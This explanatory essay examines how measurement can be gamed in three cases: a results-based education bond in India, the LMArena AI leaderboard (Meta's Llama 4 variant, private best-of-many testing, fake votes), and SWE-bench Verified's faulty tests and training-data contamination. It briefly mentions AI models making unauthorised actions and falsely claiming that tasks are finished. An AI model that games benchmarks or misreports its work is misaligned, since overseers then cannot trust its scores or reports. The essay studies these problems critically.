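Educate Girls, an Indian charity, persuades families to send their daughters to school and runs extra lessons for boys and girls in government primary schools. From 2015 to 2018 an investor financed its work in 166 schools in Rajasthan, and a separate funder repaid the investor according to the results. Most of the repayment depended on how much more the pupils learned than pupils in villages where the charity did not work. The funder was therefore paying for impact, which none of the job training measures had captured. The results were weak for two years, but a strong third year brought the learning gains to 160% of the target.

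### The contract

This kind of arrangement is called a development impact bond, although it is a set of contracts and not a tradable bond. The UBS Optimus Foundation, a charity linked to the Swiss bank UBS, provided about $270,000 and could have lost all of it. The Children's Investment Fund Foundation, a London-based philanthropy, agreed to pay for results, up to $422,000. According to GO Lab, an Oxford University research group that keeps records of such contracts, the London foundation also signed the contract with the evaluator, a non-profit firm called IDinsight. An inflated result would therefore have cost IDinsight's own client money. In the Troubled Families Programme, by contrast, councils certified the results they were paid for.

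The charity took little financial risk because it received its money in advance. One of its directors said that the charity could lose only its reputation.

### Who was tested, and how

IDinsight's *Educate Girls Development Impact Bond Final Evaluation Report* (2018) describes a randomised trial in 332 schools across 282 villages. The villages had to meet eligibility criteria based mainly on government data, and were randomly assigned to receive the programme or serve as controls, so the charity could not pick the promising ones. IDinsight usually tested matched programme and control villages in the same week and with the same surveyors, because otherwise one group might have had an extra month of school or a more lenient tester.

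The test was ASER, which Indian researchers use widely to assess basic reading and arithmetic. In maths, for example, a child moves from recognising single digits to two-digit numbers, subtraction and then division. Maths and English each have five levels. IDinsight added a sixth level to Hindi, a harder story, because able readers would otherwise have had no room to improve. The total score therefore ran from 3 to 16.

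IDinsight tested pupils at the start, in August and September 2015, and again near the end of each school year, finishing in February 2018. The programme taught grades 3 to 5. Surveyors looked for absent pupils at home, where they carried out 26% of the final year's tests. They reached 92% of the sampled pupils in programme villages and 93% in control villages, so a school could not raise its score much by telling weak pupils to stay away.

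### From a test score to a payment

A pupil's gain was the last score minus the first. On average, pupils in programme schools gained 4.96 levels and pupils in control schools gained 3.88, so the estimated effect of the programme was 1.08 levels. Without a control group, the charity could have claimed credit for all 4.96, although about 78% of that gain would probably have happened anyway.

The payment was based on total learning gains instead of averages. IDinsight added up the gains of all the pupils in programme schools and subtracted the total for control schools. This gave the charity a reason to enrol children who were far behind. Suppose 30 pupils gain five levels each, and a newly enrolled girl gains two. The average falls from 5 to 4.9, but the total rises from 150 to 152.

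The funder paid $48.28 for each extra level of learning and $935.64 for each percentage point of out-of-school girls enrolled, according to *Two years in*, an article from the American think tank Brookings. The table applies these prices to the targets, the results after two years and the final results.

| | Learning | Enrolment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 5,592 levels: $269,982 | 79%: $73,916 | $343,897 |
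| After two years | 2,895 levels: $139,771 | 73%: $68,302 | $208,072 |
| Final result | 8,940 levels: $431,623 | 92%: $86,079 | $517,702 |

At the target, learning accounts for 79% of the payment, close to the 80% the parties intended. The final total is well above the $422,000 limit, which GO Lab records as the amount paid. UBS's *Knowledge is power*, the investor's own account, puts the amount slightly lower, at the original $270,000 plus a return of $144,085. The charity was to receive 32% of that return. If the contract had ended after two years, the investor would have lost about $62,000.

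The parties changed the terms during the first year or soon after it. They lowered the learning target from 6,664 levels to 5,592 and raised the price per level from $44.37. According to Brookings, the price changed because there turned out to be fewer out-of-school girls than expected. Both changes favoured the investor, but the parties agreed to them long before the final test, and the final result would have beaten the original target by 34%.

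### Checking the enrolment lists

The enrolment measure was weaker than the learning measure. Educate Girls went door to door to list out-of-school girls aged 7 to 14, and IDinsight checked a sample of the list by visiting schools and households. When the charity reported that a girl had enrolled, a surveyor asked the head teacher to sign a form with the girl's details and show the school register. In the third year, IDinsight confirmed 148 of 155 reported enrolments. Four of the other seven were awaiting a later check, and the error rate was far below the 10% the contract allowed, so all 155 counted.

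These checks would expose an invented pupil, but they would be less likely to reveal a girl the charity had left off the list because her parents seemed impossible to persuade, unless the surveyors also visited houses where the charity had reported no one. There was no comparison group because the five organisations running the bond decided that a census of control villages would be too expensive, so nobody knows how many of the 768 girls would have enrolled anyway. The measure counted enrolment, not attendance, and IDinsight noted that many of the girls later dropped out again or moved away.

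### Two weak years and a strong one

| | Extra levels in the year | Total so far | Share of learning target | Girls enrolled so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 1,461 | 1,461 | 26% | 322 |
| Year 2 | 1,434 | 2,895 | 52% | 613 |
| Year 3 | 6,045 | 8,940 | 160% | 768 |

Pupils had received only seven weeks of lessons when IDinsight tested them in the first year, according to Brookings' *Educate Girls development impact bond could be win-win for investors and students*. That does not explain the second year's results, which were no better.

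The charity also tested pupils, and its results for both years were much more favourable than IDinsight's. UBS says this was partly because the charity's tests missed children who were often absent. These children tend to be behind, so leaving them out raises the average even if every recorded score is correct.

Staff then redesigned the programme. They grouped children by what they could already do instead of teaching whole classes together, added lessons, including some during the holidays, and visited absent pupils at home. They also introduced a new curriculum and tested pupils six times a year instead of three. Swissinfo reports that one problem staff investigated was that teachers lacked confidence in English and children confused capital and small letters.

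In *Incentives for impact*, McManus, Kitzmüller and colleagues estimate the effect at 0.07 standard deviations after the first year and 0.44 by the end of the third. A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread, and education researchers generally consider an effect above 0.3 large. Pupils who had all three years of the programme gained the most, 1.71 levels more than their counterparts in control villages.

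The headline total of 8,940 levels is less certain than the average effect. Pupils who took the first test account for 5,136 of those levels. Another 2,583 came from pupils who had missed it, whom IDinsight assumed to have started with the lowest possible score. It made the same assumption in control villages, but the programme's enrolment work could have changed which children joined the schools, so IDinsight was cautious about attributing this part of the difference to the programme. The remaining 1,221 came from girls the charity had newly enrolled, and had no comparison. Counting only pupils with a real starting score, the programme would have reached 92% of its target. But their average gain was 1.07 levels, nearly the same as for the whole sample, so the evidence that the lessons worked is strong.

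### What the trial could not show

Most of the improvement was in maths and English. The effect on Hindi, the language in which these children were learning to read, was only 0.14 levels. The ASER test does not cover science, confidence or whether a girl stays in school until she is 16. Pupils in programme schools had also practised with the test, because the charity used it for its own assessments, so some of their advantage may have come from knowing what to expect.

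The trial also did not test whether the gains lasted. The last tests took place in February 2018, as the programme was ending, and pupils who had moved beyond grade 5 had generally left the study.

The bond covered schools in one district, a small part of the charity's work. According to an article in Alliance, a philanthropy magazine, the charity said the bond took up less than 5% of its budget but at least 30% of its energy, which it called unsustainable. The London foundation contracted the evaluation separately, and the $270,000 did not pay for it. In the last round alone, surveyors visited 325 schools and tested more than 7,800 children, about half of whom the programme had never taught. Because of cost, IDinsight tested only 69% of the older pupils.

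### The bond or the measurement

An impact bond combines money in advance, freedom to change the programme, regular independent tests and a financial reward for the investor, all of which a funder could arrange separately. Because the programme villages had all four and the control villages had none, the trial measured the effect of the lessons and enrolment work, and McManus and colleagues acknowledge that it could not isolate the effect of the bond. Working from the evaluator's own trial, they think the bond created good conditions for innovation, but they leave open which parts of it mattered and whether it was the best way to pay.

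More recent evidence suggests that the financial reward was not essential. From 2019, Educate Girls expanded to four Indian states with support from the Audacious Project, a philanthropic initiative. IDinsight's *Evaluation of Educate Girls' scale-up in India* reports a randomised trial in Madhya Pradesh that ended in the 2023–24 school year. Pupils in the programme had gained only half a level more than the control group after one year, but four levels more after two years, an effect of 1.25 standard deviations. This effect is nearly three times the best result under the bond, which raises the question of how closely the lessons followed the test. The programme used the curriculum that the charity had introduced in the bond's third year, so the bond may still have contributed.

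Other bonds have the same difficulty. Village Enterprise, which helps very poor people in Kenya and Uganda start businesses, also had a bond with a randomised trial. Devex's *Development impact bond in Uganda, Kenya hits targets despite COVID-19* reports that the programme did slightly better than similar ones elsewhere, but that the effect of the bond itself was hard to measure. To estimate that effect for an education programme, a funder could randomly assign some districts a bond and others an ordinary grant, with the same budget and tests, and compare how much students learned.

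### Choosing a measure and paying for it

Independent measurement corrected an honest error in Rajasthan, where the charity's tests had missed absent pupils. But such measurement costs money and takes up time in schools, and the evaluator may not be fully independent of the people it works with. IDinsight, the evaluator, belonged to the group that ran the bond, along with the charity and the investor. When IDinsight lacked scores for some grade 5 pupils, the group chose an assumption that it expected to err in the charity's favour. The assumption added 96 levels, worth about $4,600 at the contract price.

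A comparison group requires some people to go without the programme, at least for a time. It can also become mixed with the group receiving the programme. During the trial, two programme schools each merged with a control school, and IDinsight had to drop all four from later tests.

Fixing the measurement date in advance prevents a provider from delaying measurement until its results look good, as the job training centres did. But the investor had to wait three years for its money, and if the final test had been the only one, staff would have learned too late that the early lessons were failing. Annual tests gave them that information without triggering a payment.

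Adding measures protects work that a single measure would ignore. Manheim notes that if reading and arithmetic each make up half of a school's score, art and science count for nothing, and that even a crude measure such as hours of art lessons would give them some protection. The Rajasthan bond paid for enrolment as well as learning. A larger successor in India set targets for learning alone, and critics warned that this could encourage schools to exclude weak pupils, according to Devex's *World's largest education DIB reports first year results*. But each extra measure needs a weight, and a complicated formula makes it harder for staff to know what to work on and can make gaming harder for the designer to spot.

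Another approach is to keep part of the measure secret, as schools do by setting new exam questions every year, or to choose the weights at random after the work is finished. People cannot aim at a measure they do not know, although they still need to understand the goal. Manheim warns that a secret measure gradually becomes known as people see who gets rewarded, and that choosing a measure afterwards can be unfair or invite corruption. This approach would also have been hard to use in Rajasthan, because few investors would risk $270,000 without knowing what the funder would pay for.

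Capping the reward reduces the pressure to exaggerate, but it also removes the incentive to do better once the cap is reached. With 92% of the girls enrolled, the bond reached its maximum payment at about 6,960 levels of learning, so the funder paid nothing for the last 1,980.

Random audits are cheaper than checking everything. If one record in ten is false, an auditor who checks 30 records at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. If only one in 50 is false, the chance falls to about 45%. Small samples can therefore expose widespread fabrication but often miss occasional false records. Contracts also have to tolerate honest mistakes, and a provider who knows the limit is 10% can exaggerate by slightly less.

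A funder does not need to pay for the most expensive check in every village. In the later expansion, IDinsight ran its randomised trial in one state and audited the charity's other records in samples of 344 schools, drawn at the end from nearly 60,000. As with the Canadian anti-smoking programme, once good research has linked an activity to a result, a funder can mostly just check that the activity is happening. The link may weaken as a programme grows and hires less experienced staff, so the funder would need to repeat the trial from time to time.

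## LMArena and the selection of the best score

LMArena is a public ranking of AI models, with scores that come from visitors who compare two answers without knowing which models wrote them. Developers can test many versions of a model in private and publish the score of only one. The charity in Rajasthan could not discard a bad result, and the evaluator there tested pupils on agreed dates. In April 2025, Meta advertised a high LMArena score for a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model that differed from the one it released. Later that month, researchers reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions before the launch.

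### From votes to ratings

University researchers launched the site in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. It ranks large language models, which write text in reply to a request, or prompt. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, a visitor enters a prompt, reads two answers side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so a company's reputation cannot sway it. Because visitors write their own prompts, a developer cannot simply train a model on a fixed list of questions. In *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the founders analysed the prompts and votes to check that they were varied and of good quality.

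A plain percentage of wins would favour a model that had met weak opponents. Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each AI model a rating, R, and assumes that model i beats model j with probability

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ)/400)).

The site calculates the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. Suppose model A wins 640 of 1,000 votes against model B, and B wins 640 of 1,000 against model C. The best fit puts A 100 points above B and B 100 points above C, so A is 200 points above C. The formula then predicts that A would win about 76% of votes against C, even if voters have never compared the two. Adding 500 points to every rating would not change the predictions, because they depend only on the gaps between ratings.

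### What the rating measures

An LMArena rating estimates how often visitors to the site prefer a model's answers. People often treat the highest-rated model as the most capable. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) says the ranking had enormous influence on the media, the AI industry and academic research.

The answer a visitor prefers may not come from the more capable model. A visitor who asks about tax law without knowing it, for example, may choose a clear, confident answer that is wrong. The questions are also not typical of all uses. Singh and colleagues point out that the visitors tend to be software developers, and that a sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The site also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded most long documents. Because every rating is relative, no model's rating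 falls if all of them get the same fact wrong.

### Two versions of Llama 4

In its launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog, Meta said an "experimental chat version" of Maverick had scored an "ELO of 1417 on LMArena". That score, on a rating system similar to the Elo system used in chess, put Maverick in second place. Anyone could download Maverick, but users who tried it were puzzled because it did not seem better than models ranked below it, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

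The version on Arena was "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which Meta had optimised for conversation. Arena published more than 2,000 of its battles, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Arena then tested the version Meta had released. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that it ranked below several older rival models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-4o.

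Meta replied that it experimented with many versions and was curious what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. But Meta did not say that the result did not apply to the model people could download. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta's reading of its policy "did not match what we expect from model providers", and that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Arena promised to change its rules.

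The score of 1417 was real, but it came from a different model. Collecting more votes would not have corrected this mistake, because it would only have made the estimate of that other model's score more precise.

### Correcting for length and style

Arena tries to separate how an answer looks from how good it is by using "style control", which adds features of the answers, such as length, to the Bradley–Terry calculation. If visitors comparing equally good models chose the longer answer 60% of the time, a model that always wrote the longer answer would gain about 70 points from length alone, and the calculation would subtract them.

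The correction works only for features that have been measured. It can adjust for length, but flattery and false confidence are harder to measure. It may also remove too much, since some longer answers win because the added material is useful.

Surge AI, a competitor of Arena, examined 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that visitors favor answers that look impressive over answers that are correct, and cites a winning answer that invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. If ties are ignored, voting at random would produce about as much disagreement. That would be damning if the 500 votes were typical, but Surge has a commercial interest in finding fault, and its reviewers could be wrong. Its examples are better evidence that voters sometimes reward false answers than that they do so half the time.

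### Twenty-seven private versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* came mostly from researchers at Cohere, an AI company whose own models were on the leaderboard. They became suspicious when one of those models seemed to appear in fewer battles than competing models. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models to identify themselves.

From the replies, the researchers identified 64 private models from ten organisations. Meta had 27 on the main leaderboard and 16 more on a separate image leaderboard. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. The method is approximate because models can misstate their origin. Some of Arena's own test systems, for example, replied that they were ChatGPT.

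Arena let developers withdraw private versions and did not publish those versions' scores. Singh and colleagues called this an undisclosed policy that benefited a few preferred companies. Arena replied that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the system could handle, and that Cohere itself had tested nine in 2025. It said large companies tested more versions because they developed more models. Arena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that everyone could test several versions, which suggests the earlier rules had not made this clear.

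### Why the best of many scores is too high

Testing many versions and publishing the best score would inflate that score even if every vote were honest, because a rating based on a limited number of votes includes some luck. The typical size of that luck, called the standard error, is about 347/√n points after n votes against evenly matched opponents, or about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 after 3,000.

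Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions with 3,000 votes each. Each rating is as likely to be too low as too high. But if the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 27 errors will average about two standard errors above zero, so the best score will be about 13 points too high on average. A second test of the same version would probably give a lower score because of regression to the mean, which is also why families chosen at their worst moment tended to improve.

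In practice the versions may differ in quality. If their true scores are also normally distributed, the best estimate of a version's true score, T, given its observed score, S, is

E[T | S] = m + k(S − m), where k = σ_T² / (σ_T² + σ_E²).

Here m is the average true score of the versions, σ_T is the standard deviation of their true scores, and σ_E is the standard error. If the versions are identical, k is 0 and a high score is due to luck. If they differ greatly and each has many votes, k is close to 1 and the score is close to the true score. This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

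The table compares identical versions with versions whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a value Singh and colleagues use as an illustration.

| Best of 27 versions, 3,000 votes each | Identical versions | Versions that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score above the average version | 13 points | 42 points |
| Part that is real | 0 | 38 points |
| Part that is luck | 13 points | 4 points |

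Arena is right that private testing can help a developer find its best model, at least by the standard of Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues describe the whole gain from selecting the best score as bias, and add that when versions differ, the gain does not disappear no matter how many votes the versions receive. But the part that remains is a real difference in how often voters prefer the chosen version.

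The comparison between developers can still be unfair. A company that enters one version, chosen without Arena's votes, can expect a score that is average for its own models. A rival with slightly weaker models may rank higher if it tests 27 versions and keeps the one that scores best. Choosing a version this way also favors whatever Arena's voters like, including long answers and emoticons.

### How large the effect was

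Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. Arena correctly objected that the margins overlapped, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise, but a developer who can publish the higher of two scores benefits from that noise. With margins this wide, the higher score from two identical copies would be about six points too high on average.

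The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. Some of that gap probably reflects a real difference between the two versions.

Their simulation is less convincing. The paper reports a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions in one passage, and about 100 points from testing ten in another. Arena objected that these numbers depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each. The calculation above gives about 14 points for 50 identical versions. A gain of this size would raise a model's share of votes against an equal opponent only from 50% to about 52%, but it can move the model up several places when many models have similar scores.

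Arena also argued that the bias soon disappears as new visitors vote. That depends on whether Arena keeps the old votes. If the top scorer among 27 identical versions keeps its first 3,000 votes and receives 2,000 new ones, about 8 of the 13 points it gained by luck will remain. Discarding the old votes at release would remove all 13.

### Unequal access to votes

Private testing also gave developers data. Cohere's share of Arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4% when it tested three versions instead of one. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena's data and Google 19.2%. Another 29.7% went to 83 models whose weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour, were public but whose licences restricted their use. A further 8.9% went to 41 fully open-source models. Arena replied that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total and that the researchers had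 left out models such as Llama. Most of the disagreement was over which models count as open, since the researchers' figures for the two groups add up to 38.6%.

Some models also appeared in far more battles than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in about 34% of the battles the researchers sampled. The highest figure for a model from the non-profit Allen AI was about 3%. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

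Past prompts are useful for training because visitors repeat them. About 7% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January. To estimate the advantage of training on Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model with different shares of it. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with another AI model as the judge.

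| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate without improving general knowledge. Arena pointed out that no human had voted in this experiment, so the result does not show how far a model would rise on the real leaderboard. But it supports the warning in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that developers could fit their models too closely to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

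### Models that stopped appearing

By the spring of 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena listed only 47 as retired. About 88% of open models had almost stopped appearing, compared with 80% of proprietary ones.

The Bradley–Terry method can rank models that were never compared directly, but it assumes that the conditions of comparison stay the same. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of non-English prompts rose from 24% to 44%. A model that was good at Russian but retired early would keep a rating based mostly on English prompts. In a simulation with four invented models, Singh and colleagues found that retiring one halfway through changed the order of the whole ranking. Because they gave the models very uneven skills, the simulation does not show how much retirements distorted the real ranking.

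### Fake votes

Anyone can vote, so a developer or a fan could try to raise a favourite model's rank. The attacker would have to recognise the anonymous model, for example from its style, and vote for it every time. Singh and colleagues cite Huang and others (2025), who found that such attacks were feasible and cheap, and two other studies that also suggest dishonest voters could inflate a model's rank.

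Raising a model's rating with fake votes would not take many of them. If a model has 1,500 wins and 1,500 losses against equal opponents, 100 fake wins would raise its rating by about 11 points, nearly as much as choosing the best of 27 identical versions. Arena limits votes from each internet address, tries to block automated voting, and discards votes in battles where a model reveals its identity. Singh and colleagues worried that Arena made cheating easier by telling developers their models' code names and when testing would begin. They did not investigate whether anyone had cheated, which would have required Arena's raw data.

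### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to publish every score, including those of withdrawn versions, and to limit each developer to a fixed number of private versions, such as three at a time. LMArena adopted neither proposal. In its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, revised in mid-2025, LMArena explicitly allowed every developer to test several versions, introduced a public list of retired models, and promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard.

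Arena first promised to mark a score as provisional only if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once, and to remove the mark after 2,000 new votes. The rules in force in October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, are stricter in that they treat the score of any model tested before release as preliminary, however many versions the developer tried. But they require only "enough" new votes, without giving a number.

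The rules also address the Llama 4 problem. A developer can publish a score up to two weeks before a model's general release, but must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

Arena has repeatedly changed how it selects models for battles. In December 2025, LMArena gave models with higher scores more battles. By April 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) said that models typically had an equal chance of being selected, except that new or leading models got extra battles. The October rules no longer mention the extra battles. Developers can still withdraw a private version, and Arena gives them that version's results and conversations without publishing its score. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a published score was a developer's only attempt or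 the best of 27.

### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Arena has become a large business since the dispute. It raised $100 million in May 2025, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. That September, it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies. LMArena (2026) named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it worked with. By June 2026 its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, and in October investors valued it at $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*.

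The criticism does not seem to have driven developers away. They still test models on the site under code names, and *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* describes the leaderboard as a widely cited measure of quality. Developers may pay for the detailed feedback even if they doubt the ranking.

Unlike the evaluator in Rajasthan, which was hired by the funder, Arena now earns money from companies whose models it ranks. This income gives Arena a reason to keep developers happy, although it also needs the public to trust its rankings. No evidence has emerged that it changed a rating for a customer.

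The conflict of interest may matter more as Arena begins to rank safety as well as preference. Its new "alignment" category covers unauthorised actions, false attributions and false claims that a task is finished. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* quotes the company as saying that the world needs a neutral third party to measure how safe AI is in ordinary use. Several models from OpenAI, one of the companies Arena works with, led the preliminary ranking.

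## SWE-bench Verified and what passing tests shows

SWE-bench, a benchmark for AI coding, runs each model's code against a set of tests. Code that looks impressive but does not work gets no credit, whereas visitors to LMArena sometimes vote for a confident answer that is wrong. In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that software developers had checked, and it became the standard measure of coding ability in AI companies' announcements. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that many of its tests rejected correct code and that models had seen some of the answers in training. Five months later OpenAI withdrew its support for the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement.

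### From a bug report to a task

Open-source software projects publish their code, often on the website GitHub, where users report bugs as "issues". A developer who has a fix submits the change, called a patch, in a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the main code. Researchers built SWE-bench in 2023 from merged pull requests that also changed the project's tests. The benchmark has 2,294 tasks from 12 projects, all written in the programming language Python, according to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026).

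In each task, a model receives the text of an issue and the project's code from before the fix, but not the tests. After the model submits a patch, a program runs two groups of tests. The first group failed on the old code and should pass if the patch fixes the issue. The second group passed on the old code and should still pass unless the patch has broken something. The model gets credit only if every test passes.

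One task comes from SymPy, a project for doing algebra by computer. A user reported that the function `kernS`, which turns text into a mathematical expression, crashed on the text "(2*x)/(x-1)". According to the error message, the function used a variable before giving it a value. A model has to find the function in the project's files, work out why this input causes the crash, and change the code. The hidden test runs `kernS` on the same text and checks that it returns 2x/(x − 1). Any repair that produces this result will pass.

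OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) contrasts this with a task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user complained that a function ignored a setting called `copy`. The hidden test required the repaired code to issue the exact warning that the developers had settled on while discussing the fix. The issue did not mention it, so a model could hardly pass unless it already knew the wording.

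### How OpenAI chose the 500 tasks

Tasks of the second kind made models seem less capable than they were. OpenAI therefore had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks. Three developers independently rated each task's description and tests on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI discarded a task if any developer rated either part 2 or higher or reported another major problem. Developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks and drew the 500 from the rest, including as many of the longer tasks as it could.

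GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, solved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the new set. The new set contained a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as would be expected if the developers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

The screening also narrowed what the benchmark covered. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) report that the developers expected an experienced engineer to need less than an hour for about 90% of the tasks and more than four hours for only three. Bug fixes made up 87% of the tasks, and nearly half the tasks came from one project, the web framework Django. A score of 70% therefore meant that a model could make 70% of a set of mostly small, clearly described repairs to well-known Python projects.

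The best score had reached 74.9% by August 2025, but it rose only to 80.9% over the next six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tasks caused the remaining failures.

### Tests that reject correct code

*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flawed tests that rejected correct code, although its detailed account also counts flaws in the task descriptions.

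In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required details that a correct solution did not need. For example, a user of Pylint, a tool for checking Python code, asked for its diagrams to show the types of variables. The developer who made the change happened to name a new function `get_annotation`, and the tests load that function by name. A model that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail before the tests checked whether its solution worked.

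In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description did not mention. One SymPy pull request fixed three issues, but the task described only one. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI audited 138 tasks that a model often failed, where wrong tests are most likely to turn up, so the 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI found 82 flawed tasks, or 16% of the 500. The total could be higher, since OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, and some of those may have tests that accept bad code.

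Other researchers found fewer wrong tests. One estimate comes from *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do.

| Study | What reviewers checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved | 14 invalid tasks, suggesting that 5% to 10% of the whole set was invalid |
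| OpenAI | 138 tasks that o3 often failed | 82 flawed tasks, at least 16% of the whole set |
| METR | 31 patches, for 27 tasks, that had failed the tests | One task whose tests had rejected a valid patch |

METR's result is more consistent with OpenAI's than it seems. METR found one case in 27 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%. METR also asked project maintainers whether they would merge the rejected patches, which is a stricter standard than whether the code works.

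### Answers in the training data

If the 82 flawed tasks were impossible, the maximum score would be about 84%. But a model from Anthropic later scored 93.9%, according to a Hacker News comment by Ofir Press, one of the benchmark's creators. That is about 470 tasks, so the model must have solved at least 50 of the 82. OpenAI's engineers may have overestimated the difficulty of some tasks, and the model may have guessed what others required, or it may have seen the answers.

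Contamination is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Developers train models on public code, and the projects in SWE-bench had published both the issues and the fixes. OpenAI warned of this risk when it released the Verified set. In the 2026 audit, it found that GPT-5.2, one of its own models, had solved 31 tasks that seemed almost impossible. The tests for one of these, from Django, required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added a parameter with that name in about version 4.1.

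OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about each task over up to 15 turns. GPT-5 had the answers and could vary its questions, and another model checked whether it had revealed too much. All three reproduced details of some tasks that they should not have had access to. Google's Gemini 3 Flash was given only a task's ID and produced details of the description and the exact fix. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

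The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI did not publish how many, or how many points this added to each score. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to discredit the benchmark, because Anthropic's models had led on it for most of its history. Still, anyone can compare the published examples, including one from an OpenAI model, with the original fixes.

Studies of older benchmarks suggest that the effect can be large. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) cites research on two sets of short programming problems, where models performed better on the problems most similar to their training data than on the least similar, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Part of the gap may arise because common problems are also easier.

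Contamination also makes wrong tests more damaging. A skilled model that was not trained on the Pylint fix will probably give the function another name and fail, while a weaker model that memorized the fix can pass. As leading models come to solve nearly all the sound tasks, the differences between their scores depend more on the flawed tasks, and therefore on memorization.

### The same faults in the replacement

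OpenAI advised developers to report scores on SWE-bench Pro, which Scale AI built from longer and more realistic tasks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes its public set as 731 tasks in four programming languages. A day after OpenAI's recommendation, a post on the forum LessWrong argued that *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*. A commenter who had audited the whole benchmark estimated that 15% to 24% of its tasks were unsolvable.

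OpenAI published its own audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, in July 2026. An automated filter first flagged 286 of the 731 tasks in the public set. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the set) to be broken after reviewing their findings. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken overall, and it retracted its recommendation.

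This audit also counted tests lenient enough to accept incomplete work. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agents chose it in 4.1%. Correcting the benchmark could therefore lower some scores as well as raise others. The best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and nobody has calculated how much of that rise came from faulty tasks.

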